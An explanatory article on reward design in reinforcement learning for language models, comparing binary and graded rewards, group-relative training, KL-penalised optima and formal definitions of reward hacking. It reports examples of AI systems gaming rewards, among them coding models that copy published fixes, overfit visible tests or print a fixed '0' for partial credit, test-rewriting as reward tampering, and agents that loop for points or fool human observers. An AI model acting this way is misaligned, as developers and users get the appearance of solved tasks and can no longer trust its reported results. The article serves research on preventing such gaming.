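# Graded rewards, reward hacking and potential-based partial credit in reinforcement learning

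## Success signals, proxies and reward hacking

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The simplest reward a designer can choose is 1 for a success and 0 for anything else. A graded reward also uses values in between, so that a near miss scores higher than a hopeless attempt. Graded rewards make it easier to get learning started, but they also reward failed attempts, and an agent can settle into collecting those partial rewards. This is an old problem in robotics and game playing, and it matters again because developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models on mathematics and programming tasks that a program can mark.

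### Rewards, returns and optimal policies

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing: for every state, it gives the probability of each action. The return of an attempt is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

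return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, and a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. Discounting therefore favours reaching the reward sooner. If attempts have a fixed maximum length, designers can set γ to 1.

The value of a policy in a state is the expected return from following that policy from that state onward. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state. More than one policy can be optimal.

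A coding agent is a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands. Suppose it receives a faulty program and a description of what the program should do, edits the program over several steps, and submits the result. Ten tests then check the submission, each by running the program on one input and comparing the output with the expected output. The state is the current text of the program and everything the agent has read and done so far. An action is an edit or a command, and the policy is the language model itself.

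Suppose the reward is 1 at the end if all ten tests pass and 0 otherwise, and γ is 1. The expected return is then the probability of passing all ten, an identity that *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) states for any reward of 0 or 1. An optimal policy maximizes this probability. With a different reward, a different policy may be optimal.

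The policy an agent learns can also differ from the optimal one. Training searches for policies with higher reward, but it often stops well short of the best one. A reward can therefore be nearly useless for learning even if its optimal policy is exactly the intended one.

### The goal, the tests and the reward

Three things in this example are easy to confuse. The intended goal is a correct program. The success criterion is that all ten tests pass. The proxy reward is the number the training code computes, which may be the success criterion written as 1 or 0, or something else, such as the fraction of tests passed.

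Even a success criterion that people commonly treat as the truth can miss much of the goal. *SWE-Proof* (2026) reports an audit of AI-written patches, or code changes, for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects. For every patch that passed all the benchmark's tests, an adversarial auditor tried to write a new test that the patch would fail and the reference fix would pass. The auditor succeeded for 26.8% of these patches. That figure may somewhat overstate the share of wrong patches, since the audit uses the reference fix as the standard and a bug report can leave open what should happen on an unusual input.

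*SWE-ABS* (2026) describes such tests as necessary but not sufficient, meaning that a correct patch must pass them but an incorrect one may pass too. "Necessary" is probably too strong, because a correct program can fail a faulty test. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, Alibaba, 2026) describes tests that hard-code a typo as the expected output and others that check something unrelated to the task. In training, test errors reinforce wrong behaviour when an incorrect program passes and penalise right behaviour when a correct one fails.

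### How finely a reward pays, and when

A binary success reward is 1 if the attempt meets the success criterion and 0 otherwise. A graded reward can also take values in between, so attempts that fall short can still receive some reward. Either kind can be given once at the end of an attempt or at every step.

| | Once, at the end | At every step |
|---|---|---|
| Two values | 1 if all ten tests pass, 0 otherwise | 1 for each edit that a grader accepts, 0 for each edit it rejects |
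| Graded | 0.7 if seven of the ten tests pass | a score between 0 and 1 for each edit |

*SecureCodeRL* (2026) describes a reward that is graded but arrives only once. A program earns 0.2 if its syntax is valid, 0.4 if it also runs without an error, and 0.6 if it also prints anything. Passing tests raises the total to 0.6 + 0.4 × k/T, where k is the number of tests passed out of T. A program that passes seven of ten tests gets 0.88, while one that runs, prints something irrelevant and passes no tests gets 0.6.

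*DeepSeekMath* (2024) used a process reward model, a learned model that scores each step of reasoning, to give rewards at every step. The paper calls this process supervision, as opposed to outcome supervision, which gives a score only at the end.

The words "sparse" and "dense" blur the two choices. A sparse reward is almost always zero, and a dense one gives information on most steps or attempts. By that standard, the fraction of tests passed is dense because most attempts get an informative number, but it doesn't show which of the agent's edits helped.

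### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that harm the intended goal or do nothing for it. In a well-known case, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to spin in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the course. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) cite this case in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* before giving a stricter, formal definition. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if some change of policy raises the expected return under the proxy and lowers it under the true reward. The looser definition also includes changes that raise the proxy reward without helping or harming the goal.

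*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), lists other names for reward hacking or parts of it, including reward gaming, specification gaming and reward overoptimisation. Reward tampering is a special case in which the agent corrupts the process that produces the reward, for instance by rewriting the tests.

The exploitation surface of a reward is the set of behaviours that raise it without raising the chance of real success. Even a binary reward has one, since our coding agent could recognise the ten test inputs and print the expected outputs, edit the tests, or look up a published fix. The Qwen Team reviewed what its own model did in training under a pass/fail reward. In 4.32% of attempts the model retrieved some artefact of the solution, and those attempts passed 72.34% of the time, against 59.99% for all attempts. A copied fix may be correct,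 but the agent has not debugged anything, and it can't copy a fix for a bug that nobody has fixed yet. The model fitted its code to visible tests in 30.00% of attempts, and these passed less often than average, at 51.62%. This doesn't show that overfitting is ineffective, since an agent may resort to it mostly when it is stuck.

Under a graded reward, a model can earn something without solving the task. In *Agnostics* (2025), researchers trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to solve programming problems in Lua. A program that passed every test earned 1, and one that ran without an error but gave a wrong output earned 0.2. Reward from partial credit rose faster than reward from full solutions. In the attempts that the researchers inspected, the model often announced a "draft" and wrote a program that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0", which was an easier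 way to earn reward reliably than solving the problem. When the researchers counted only full solutions, the resulting models scored below the comparison model.

### Learning from a group of attempts

Despite results like that, researchers still reward some failed attempts. Much of the reason is how current methods learn from rewards.

The training algorithm for a language model raises the probability of actions from good attempts and lowers the probability of actions from bad ones, so it needs a baseline to compare them against. In reinforcement learning, the advantage of an action is how much better it does than the policy's average from the same state. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an older method, trains a second network to estimate that average, often one about as large as the model itself. Group-relative training drops the second network. Instead, the model makes several attempts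 at the same task, and the algorithm compares each attempt with the rest of the group. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) points out that this also cancels out the difficulty of the task, because every attempt in the group is at the same task.

Two versions are common. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, computes

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

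RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which *Back to Basics* (2024) applied to language models, subtracts the mean reward of the other attempts from each attempt's reward and doesn't divide the result by anything. With a single reward at the end, every step of an attempt gets the same advantage, whether it is a useful edit or a pointless one.

Suppose the coding agent makes four attempts at its task and one passes all ten tests. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Under GRPO, the success has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The update makes the successful sequence of edits more likely and the others less likely.

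If all four attempts fail, every reward equals the mean of 0, so the GRPO formula becomes 0 divided by 0. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows standard implementations in setting the advantage to 0, which is also what RLOO gives. The reward then produces no update, even if one attempt passed seven tests and another passed one.

| Rewards of the four attempts | GRPO advantages | RLOO advantages |
|---|---|---|
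| 1, 0, 0, 0 (one success, binary reward) | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 | 1, −0.33, −0.33, −0.33 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 (all fail, binary reward) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.7, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 (all fail, fraction of tests passed) | 1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 | 0.4, 0, 0, −0.4 |

The last row shows why partial credit can help. No attempt has succeeded, yet the update now favours the one that passed seven tests. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, rewards of 0.07, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.01 would give exactly the same advantages. In a group where every attempt fails, making the partial credit ten times smaller therefore doesn't weaken its effect on the model under GRPO, though it does under RLOO.

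If the agent succeeds with probability p on each attempt, a group of G attempts contains both successes and failures with probability 1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this formula to show that whole-group failure affects hard questions most. At one success per hundred attempts, only about 8% of groups of eight are mixed.

In real training, more groups can produce no update than the average success rate would suggest. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using groups of four attempts at each problem. In one logged run of 800 groups, 69.25% produced no update, because every attempt failed (54.75%) or every attempt succeeded (14.50%). If every problem had been equally hard, the model's starting accuracy of about 25% would have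 implied a figure of about 32%. But difficulty varied. In attempts sampled at the start of training, the model got every answer wrong on more than half the problems and every answer right on over a fifth.

Partial credit is one of several remedies for dead groups. Nie and colleagues doubled the group size from four to eight, and accuracy after training rose from 28.4% to 81.7%. They also tried a fixed reference point, with an advantage of +1 for any success and −1 for any failure, so that an all-fail group still pushes the model away from what it just did. That gave 73.8% with groups of four and 85.8% with groups of eight. Another option is to keep sampling until a group contains both successes and failures. A model can also still learn when many groups are dead. Verma nearly stopped a run on hard competition mathematics because 70% of its steps showed zero reward, then found that the model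 was learning steadily from the rest.

These remedies work only if the agent sometimes succeeds. In another of Verma's runs, the task was so far beyond the model that the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps, a problem that no realistic group size would fix. The recommendation from that run was to start with an easier task and gradually increase the difficulty. When no easier version is available, the obvious alternative is to reward partial progress.

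Any score that differs between the attempts restores the update, even if it has little to do with success. *RLVP* (2026) illustrates this with four failed attempts at one bug fix. A bonus for running the tests or making measurable progress, and a penalty for destructive commands or editing the test files, gives the four different scores. But an agent could also collect the bonus by running the tests repeatedly without fixing anything.

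The Qwen Team found that tasks no attempt ever solves are much more likely to be defective, with unclear instructions or tests that don't match the instructions. Partial credit on such a task can reward progress towards the wrong goal.

Partial credit raises two questions. The first is whether rewarding near misses gives an agent more ways to exploit the reward, and how much that matters in actual training. The second is whether a designer can give partial credit along the way while only success counts in the end. A careless bonus won't achieve this. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a football-playing agent that earns extra reward for touching the ball and may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. It also describes potential-based shaping, which rewards changes in an estimate of progress and leaves the best policy unchanged.

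## How a graded reward changes which behaviour is best

Suppose the coding agent can learn to fix bugs in one of two styles. In style A, it patches the common cases and always passes exactly eight of the ten tests. In style B, it rewrites the faulty part of the program, and passes all ten tests 30% of the time but only two the rest of the time.

| Reward | Average for style A | Average for style B |
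|---|---|---|
| Fraction of tests passed | 0.80 | 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44 |
| 1 for all ten tests, 0 otherwise | 0 | 0.30 |

The binary reward makes the agent maximise its chance of success, which favours style B, whereas the pass rate makes it maximise its average score, which favours style A even though style A never fixes the bug. The right ranking depends on the goal. A program that passes eight tests may be the more useful starting point if a programmer is going to finish the job by hand, but style A is useless if the program has to work as submitted.

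### When the two rewards agree

Let p be a policy's chance of success and m the average score of its failed attempts. The binary reward averages p. The graded reward averages

p + (1 − p)m = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − m).

So under the graded reward, the best policy has the smallest product of failure rate and average shortfall when it fails. This product is 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 for style A and 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 for style B. Style B would have to succeed more than 75% of the time to score higher than style A.

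A graded reward and a pass/fail reward rank two policies the same way if the policies' failures score equally well on average, or if the policy that succeeds more often also has failures that score higher on average. They also agree on the best policy whenever some available policy always succeeds, because only a full success earns the maximum reward of 1. The best policy can therefore change only when no available policy always succeeds, which is the case for most tasks hard enough to be worth training on.

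Smaller partial credit makes the graded reward less likely to disagree with the success rate about which policy is better. If no failure can earn more than c, a policy with success rate p₂ always earns a higher average reward than one with success rate p₁ when p₂ − p₁ is greater than c(1 − p₁). With a cap of 0.1, style B easily earns more than style A. *RefineRL* (2026) instead squares the fraction of tests that a program passes before its first failure, which cuts the reward for the early tests. If style A fails only the last two tests, and style B's failures pass only the first two, squaring gives them average rewards of 0.64 and 0.33. Style A still earns more, and it would take a sixth power to reverse the order.

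The argument for taking this risk is that a failed program may still be mostly right. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) gives 0.25 to a program that passes 4 of 16 tests, arguing that programs that fail only on corner cases contain useful information for training. But the fraction of tests passed is a rough guide to how close a program is to being correct. Tests differ in difficulty, as *Beyond Binary* (2026) points out, and style A's eight passes may all be on easy tests.

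### Settling for safe partial credit

With styles A and B, the agent settles for partial credit because that gives it more reward. But an agent can also get stuck on partial credit when it could achieve full success and would get more reward for it.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse how this happens under policy gradient, the family of training methods that includes GRPO and RLOO. In their simplest setting there is one task and a fixed list of possible outputs, and the model has a separate adjustable number, called a logit, for each output. A higher logit makes an output more probable. During training each logit changes at the rate

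probability of the output × (its reward − the current average reward).

In a simulation, the researchers used rewards of 1 for the correct answer, 0.8 for a near miss and −1 for everything else. Suppose the model starts with a 1% chance of giving the correct answer and a 50% chance of giving the near miss, with the other 49% spread over many wrong answers. The average reward is −0.08. The correct answer's logit grows at a rate of 0.01 × 1.08 ≈ 0.011 and the near miss's at 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.44, about forty times as fast. Because probabilities must sum to 1, the correct answer at first becomes less likely. By the time the model gives the near miss almost every time, the correct answer is so rare that its logit hardly changes.

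Shang and colleagues compare this with a second reward that gives the near miss the lowest possible score. If the correct answer starts with probability q, training with the second reward takes at most on the order of 1/q steps, while escaping the near miss under the first takes at least on the order of 1/q^(14/13). As q shrinks, the guaranteed ratio between the two times grows slowly but without limit.

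That proof treats the outputs as having nothing in common. The researchers also show that if the near miss and the correct answer share features, so that learning one makes the other more likely, the near miss need not delay learning the correct answer. If their features conflict, the delay is even longer, and the model may never reach the correct answer. For our coding agent, a program that lacks one branch is probably a step towards the correct program, but one that prints the expected outputs for eight known inputs probably isn't.

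The same paper tests the idea on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, using GRPO. Each prompt contained two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. The partial-credit reward gave 0.5 for each constraint satisfied, while the binary reward gave 1 for satisfying both and 0 otherwise. Both rewards are highest when both constraints are satisfied, so any difference in the results comes from learning, not from a change in the best policy. When the model began much better at one constraint than the other, it sometimes learned only the easier one with partial credit but could learn both with the binary reward. When the model was about equally likely to satisfy either constraint at the start, both rewards tended to work. For some unequal pairs, however, the model learned both constraints quickly with partial credit and failed to learn with the binary reward. A large difference in starting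 difficulty therefore suggests that partial credit may fail, but doesn't reliably predict it.

### Collecting the same payment again

A reward for each step of progress has a different weakness if the agent can earn it more than once. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, the boat-racing agent mentioned in the opening section. The game, CoastRunners, gives points for hitting targets along the route but none directly for completing the course. OpenAI had added it to an internal benchmark, assuming the score would reflect finishing the race.

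The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored 20% higher on average than human players, and higher than it could have by completing the course normally. Training had therefore found the better policy under the score. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) treats the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy.

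It doesn't take a large payment to do this. Suppose finishing a race takes 15 steps, pays 1 and ends the attempt, and γ is 0.99. Finishing is then worth 0.86. If a target that pays 0.2 reappears every ten steps, circling it forever is worth

0.2 × (0.99¹⁰ + 0.99²⁰ + …) = 1.89.

When an agent can collect partial rewards repeatedly, it can earn more by never finishing. A single score at the end of each attempt avoids this problem because the agent receives it only once. Rewarding each step of a language model's reasoning can bring the problem back, because the model can earn more by writing more steps.

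### Earning points for form

Partial credit often goes to a visible sign of progress, which an agent may be able to produce without making progress. Krakovna and colleagues recount a case in which researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The researchers rewarded the agent for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face without any stacking.

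*Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) describes a similar risk in code. The agent writes programs that load data and train a model. A program that fails completely gets −10, plus 0.1 for each expected progress message, such as "loaded data", in its output. An agent that wrote these messages itself could print them all without loading anything, so the researchers had a separate copy of the language model insert them.

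In *Agnostics*, a program that ran but gave wrong output earned 0.2, so printing a fixed "0" was a safe way to get that reward. A real attempt that runs also earns at least 0.2, so the dummy program earns more on average only if real attempts often crash or time out. If a real attempt succeeds with probability p and crashes or times out with probability e, its average reward is p + 0.2(1 − p − e), which is below 0.2 when e is more than four times p. This is plausible for a small model facing hard problems in Lua, a language it knows poorly. On held-out problems, the comparison model solved 24.76% on a single attempt, while two models trained with the partial credit solved 13.33% and 15.62%.

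Giving more credit for form makes the dummy program attractive in more cases. Under the staged reward in *SecureCodeRL*, a program that prints anything earns 0.6. An agent that solves the task half the time and otherwise writes programs that have valid syntax but crash averages 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, the same as an agent that ignores the task and always prints a single character.

### Selecting a learned scorer's errors

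When no program can measure what a designer wants, the designer can train a model to score the outputs. If a thousand answers are equally bad and the model gives each a score of 0.5 plus a random error, the answers score the same on average, but a policy that maximises the score will choose the one with the largest error in its favour. A learned pass/fail grader also makes mistakes, but it rewards one wrong answer over another only when it mistakes one for a correct answer, whereas even a small error in a graded score is enough to do so.

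Training can also move the model towards unusual outputs, where the scorer is less reliable. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, argue that learned image scorers are accurate only for images like those in their training data. They also show that a scorer that measures just one feature can be exploited. For example, an image generator rewarded by text-recognition software learned to produce noisy pictures with blurred backgrounds. Human judges can also be fooled. In another case from Krakovna and colleagues, a simulated robot hand hovered between the camera and an object, so it seemed to the person watching to be grasping the object.

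### The optimum with a penalty for leaving a reference model

Developers often limit how much training changes a language model by penalising it for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The best policy under this penalty has a simple formula, which shows exactly where a graded reward moves probability.

For a single task, let π(y) be the probability that the policy gives to output y, ref(y) the probability that the reference model gives to it, and r(y) its reward. The usual penalty is the KL divergence, which is 0 when two models agree on the probability of every output and positive otherwise:

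KL(π, ref) = average of log(π(y)/ref(y)), over outputs from π.

Training then maximises

J(π) = average of r(y) − β × KL(π, ref),

where β is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best π, consider the policy

π*(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/ref(y)) + β log Z.

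Put this in place of r(y) in J(π), and the terms with ref(y) cancel:

J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π, π*).

Z doesn't depend on π and a KL divergence is never negative, so J is highest when KL(π, π*) is 0. This happens only when π is π*. Dymetman (2026) presents this proof in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* for any reward with an upper limit and any reference model that gives every output a nonzero probability. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to 2007 work in control theory, before it was used with language models.

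Dividing the formula for one output by the formula for another removes Z:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = ref(y₁)/ref(y₂) × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β).

Under a binary reward, any two successes have the same reward, so the last factor is 1. If the reference model is nine times as likely to write one correct fix as another, so is the best policy. The relative odds of any two failures also stay the same. Only the odds of success against failure change, increasing by a factor of exp(1/β).

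A graded reward also changes the odds within each of these groups. Suppose the reference model writes a program that passes all ten tests 5% of the time, one that passes eight 45% of the time, and one that passes two 50% of the time. With β = 0.2, the best policies are:

| Tests passed | Reference model | Best policy, binary reward | Best policy, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 89% | 22% |
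| 8 | 45% | 5% | 74% |
| 2 | 50% | 6% | 4% |

Rewarding the pass rate multiplies the odds of eight passes against two by exp(0.6/0.2), or about 20. Most of the probability goes to near misses, because they score well and the reference model already produced many of them. At any fixed β, partial credit for failures makes the best policy less likely to succeed, because it adds weight to failures and none to successes. Lowering β weakens the penalty and reduces this drop in the success rate. At β = 0.05, the best policy under the pass rate succeeds 86% of the time.

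This calculation assumes the model can give any probability to any output, so with a weak enough penalty both rewards lead to near-certain success. But the agent choosing between styles A and B couldn't tell in advance which rewrites would work, so it couldn't keep the good ones and drop the rest.

*Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) applies the formula to a reward that rises by a sixth for each of six thresholds met. The lowest is passing all tests with inputs up to length 100, and the highest is passing every test. The best policy for this reward is the normalized geometric mean of the six policies that are each best for one threshold. The easiest threshold therefore counts as much as full success. In the experiment, partial credit made the reward smoother but didn't raise the final share of problems the model solved.

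The pass rate gives every success a score of 1, so it doesn't change the odds of one success relative to another. A learned scorer usually does, because it gives successes different scores. If it gives one correct answer 0.95 and another 0.85, the odds of the first over the second rise by a factor of 1.6 at β = 0.2 and 7.4 at β = 0.05. This helps if the first answer is better. If the difference is a scoring error, a weaker penalty (smaller β) increases the error's effect.

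A stronger penalty also discourages the model from producing good outputs that are rare in the reference model. He and colleagues reduce this problem by penalising only the images whose scores seem least reliable, meaning those that the main scorer ranks much higher than two other scorers do. They found that penalising about 10% of images was enough to prevent reward hacking.

As β approaches 0, the best policy under a binary reward approaches the reference model with its failures removed. With no penalty, every policy that always succeeds is equally good, including one that gives the same correct answer every time. Dymetman argues that real models tend towards this repetitive extreme even with a penalty, because they can't represent the ideal policy exactly. In a toy example, one candidate policy succeeds 93% of the time with almost the ideal mix of answers, while another succeeds 98% of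 the time but gives the same answer in 88% of attempts. When β is small enough, the second scores higher on the objective. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* traces part of this loss of variety to the ideal policy itself, which in common settings tends to concentrate on few answers even when all correct answers earn the same reward, as they do under a binary reward.

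### When a format bonus outweighs correctness

Developers who train models to reason often add a small reward for putting the final answer in a required format, such as a box where the verifier can find it. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, work out when this bonus dominates the reward.

Let the reward be c for a correct answer, f for a wrong answer in the right format and n for anything else, with c greater than f and f greater than n. A correct answer always has the right format. The average reward is then

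n + (c − f) × P(correct) + (f − n) × P(format),

where P(correct) and P(format) are the chances of a correct answer and of a well-formatted one. Zhou and colleagues look at how training changes the reasoning that comes before the answer. The update has two parts. One favours reasoning that leads to correct answers, with weight (c − f) × P(correct). The other favours reasoning that leads to well-formatted answers, with weight (f − n) × P(format).

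If c = 1, f = 0.1 and n = 0, and the model gets a hard problem right 1% of the time and formats its answer properly 90% of the time, the weights are 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for correctness and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for format. The format bonus is a tenth of the full reward, but format has ten times the weight of correctness. Correctness has the larger weight only when the model gets the problem right more than 10% of the time.

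Making f negative, so that every wrong answer is penalised, doesn't solve this. As Zhou and colleagues note, only the differences c − f and f − n matter. Setting c, f and n to 1, −0.5 and −1 makes f − n a third of c − f, whereas before it was a ninth.

The effect of the format bonus depends on how often each line of reasoning ends in a well-formatted answer, as well as on the weights. If every line of reasoning does, the bonus doesn't favour any of them, and its part of the update is zero whatever its weight. The bonus does harm when the reasoning that might solve the problem is also more likely to break the format. Suppose long reasoning gives a correct answer 5% of the time but runs out of space before any answer 50% of the time. With c = 1, f = 0.1 and n = 0, its average reward is 0.05 + 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.095. A quick guess that is always well formatted and right 1% of the time has an average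 reward of 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.109. The bonus makes guessing the better policy, although a guess is only a fifth as likely to be right.

Under GRPO, shrinking a format bonus does not weaken its effect on training when every attempt in a group is wrong and only some are well formatted. The rewards in that group differ only by the bonus, so dividing by their standard deviation cancels out its size. The same applies to other kinds of partial credit.

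Zhou and colleagues suggest dividing the correctness reward by P(correct) and the format reward by P(format), with both probabilities estimated from the current batch of attempts. In the example, this restores the designer's weights of 0.9 and 0.1. It doesn't help with a problem the model never solves in the batch, because the rewards for those attempts still differ only by format.

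## When a proxy can be optimised without harm

In the examples so far, an agent could raise its proxy reward while succeeding less often. Skalse and colleagues asked which proxies make this impossible. A proxy and a true reward are unhackable, the opposite of hackable as defined in the opening section, if raising the expected proxy return never lowers the expected true return, though it may leave it unchanged. Whether two rewards are unhackable depends on the set of available policies. The definition covers every pair of policies in that set because nobody can predict which ones training will pass through.

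Two kinds of proxy are unhackable but uninteresting. A trivial reward gives every policy the same return, so an agent learns nothing from it. An equivalent reward ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, so a designer who could write one would already have solved the problem of specifying the goal. A useful proxy would lie between these two, leaving out some detail of the goal but never ranking a worse policy above a better one.

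### Two arrows

Suppose the coding agent writes only three kinds of program, which pass ten, eight or two of the ten tests. Let x be its chance of passing ten and y its chance of passing eight. Each policy is then a point (x, y), and the expected returns are

binary reward: x

pass rate: x + 0.8y + 0.2(1 − x − y) = 0.2 + 0.8x + 0.6y.

Both formulas are linear, so each return rises fastest in one direction, which is the same at every point. That direction is (1, 0) for the binary reward and (0.8, 0.6) for the pass rate. In this diagram, moving right raises the chance of ten passes and moving up raises the chance of eight:

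```
step (-0.1, +0.2) \          /  pass rate (0.8, 0.6)
                   \      /
                    \  /
                     o----------> binary reward (1, 0)
```

A step raises a return if its angle with that return's arrow is less than 90°, and lowers it if the angle is more than 90°. The step on the left makes an angle of 80° with the pass-rate arrow and 117° with the binary arrow. It changes the policy's chances of ten, eight and two passes from 30%, 30% and 40% to 20%, 50% and 30%. The average pass rate rises from 0.62 to 0.66, while the success rate falls from 0.3 to 0.2.

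If two arrows point in different directions, some step raises one return and lowers the other. A shorter step in the same direction has the same effect, so the problem appears near any policy that has room to move in every direction. It is absent only if the arrows point the same way, which makes the rewards equivalent, or if one arrow has zero length, which makes that reward trivial.

The same geometry holds for tasks with many steps. The visit count of an action in a state is the expected number of times the policy takes that action there, with later visits discounted by γ per step. Expected return is the sum of reward × visit count over all states and actions, so it is linear in the visit counts. Skalse and colleagues show that small changes of policy can move the visit counts in every direction the environment allows. This implies their main theorem, that if a set of policies contains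 an open set (some policy and all policies close enough to it), two non-trivial rewards are unhackable on that set only if they are equivalent. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the same theorem by comparing the gradients of the two returns, and extends it to agents that train in an inaccurate simulation of their environment.

Ignoring bad policies doesn't help, because the set of all policies within a fixed margin of the best proxy return also contains an open set. For example, a policy that passes all ten tests 90% of the time and two tests otherwise has an average pass rate of 0.92. A policy that passes all ten 85% of the time and eight otherwise has a higher average pass rate, 0.97, but a lower success rate, 85% instead of 90%.

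In this example, the best policy under both rewards is always to pass ten tests. Hackability depends on the whole ranking of policies, so a hackable proxy can have the same best policy as the true reward. Potential-based shaping, covered in a later section, avoids the theorem by changing every policy's return by the same amount.

### When there are only a few policies

Two rewards can be unhackable without being trivial or equivalent when the agent has a finite set of policies, because it cannot change its policy in arbitrarily small steps. Suppose it can choose only between always passing ten tests, always passing eight and always passing two. The binary reward gives these policies 1, 0 and 0, and the pass rate gives them 1, 0.8 and 0.2. The two rewards never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, so they are unhackable. They are not equivalent, because only the binary reward treats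 eight passes and two as equal.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any true reward, a finite set of policies has a proxy of this kind. Their argument amounts to gradually turning the true reward's arrow until it points the opposite way, which reverses every ranking. Two policies must tie before they can swap places, so the reward at the first tie gives equal value to some policies that the true reward ranks differently, but reverses no ranking. In our example, turning the pass-rate arrow clockwise produces the first tie at (1, 0), which is the binary reward.

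The original theorem required only two policies with different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* points out that this isn't enough. If the agent has only two policies, one that always passes ten tests and one that always passes two, a reward can rank either policy first or make them tie, and a tie makes the reward trivial. The same problem arises whenever all the visit counts lie on a single line, because a reward that ties two policies with different visit counts then ties every policy. The corrected theorem excludes this case.

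Adding one policy can make two rewards hackable again. Style B from the previous section has a higher success rate than always passing eight tests but a lower average pass rate. Removing randomness from the policy doesn't solve this if the agent trains on many bugs. A policy that passes eight tests on each of 100 bugs has the same averages as style A, and one that passes ten tests on 30 bugs and two on the other 70 has the same averages as style B.

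### Pass/fail as a simplification

So far, the goal has been full success and the proxy has been the pass rate. Suppose instead that the goal is the graded score, perhaps because a programmer will finish the job and each test passed saves the same amount of work. A pass/fail reward then looks like a coarser version of the goal.

Skalse and colleagues call one reward a simplification of another if it keeps every tie between policies, reverses no ranking and turns at least one strict ranking into a tie. By this definition, the pass/fail reward is a simplification of the graded goal if every available policy either always succeeds or never does, and at least two of the failing policies have different average scores. Policies that always succeed rank first under both rewards, and the others tie at 0 under pass/fail.

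The condition does not hold for most tasks worth training on, where success rates lie between 0 and 1. If the goal is the pass rate, the binary reward is the harmful proxy, because optimising it moves the agent away from that goal, from style A to style B.

Ignoring details can also cause problems without any randomness. In another example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot chooses which rooms to clean and gets a reward of 1 for each. If the attic is really worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, the equal rewards are a simplification. If the kitchen is worth 3, the robot gets more reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom than the kitchen alone, although the kitchen is worth more than both together. The pass rate has the same flaw when one test matters more than two others combined.

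### Allowing small disagreements

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts tiny disagreements and policies that training would almost never find. They suggest a looser version that ignores a disagreement unless the true returns differ by more than a margin ε.

Small partial credit meets this looser standard when success is the goal. If no failed attempt can earn more than 0.1, the previous section's bound on capped partial credit implies that any policy change that raises the graded return lowers the success rate by less than ten percentage points, if at all.

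### Proxies that correlate with the goal

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that Skalse and colleagues' definition is too strict to separate reasonable proxies from absurd ones. Their alternative starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. A proxy is reasonable if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

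In one simulation, a few automated cars share a motorway with human drivers. Average speed correlates with short journeys under normal driving, but the trained cars learned to block the on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway sped up while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

The same definition applies to the coding agent. The base policy is the reference model from the previous section, which passes ten tests 5% of the time, eight tests 45% of the time and two tests 50% of the time. If the goal is full success, its correlation with the pass rate under this policy is 0.36. A policy that always passes eight tests counts as reward hacking, because it reduces the rate of full success from 5% to 0.

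Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much true reward a policy gains over the base policy:

(true gain)/σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [(proxy gain)/σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

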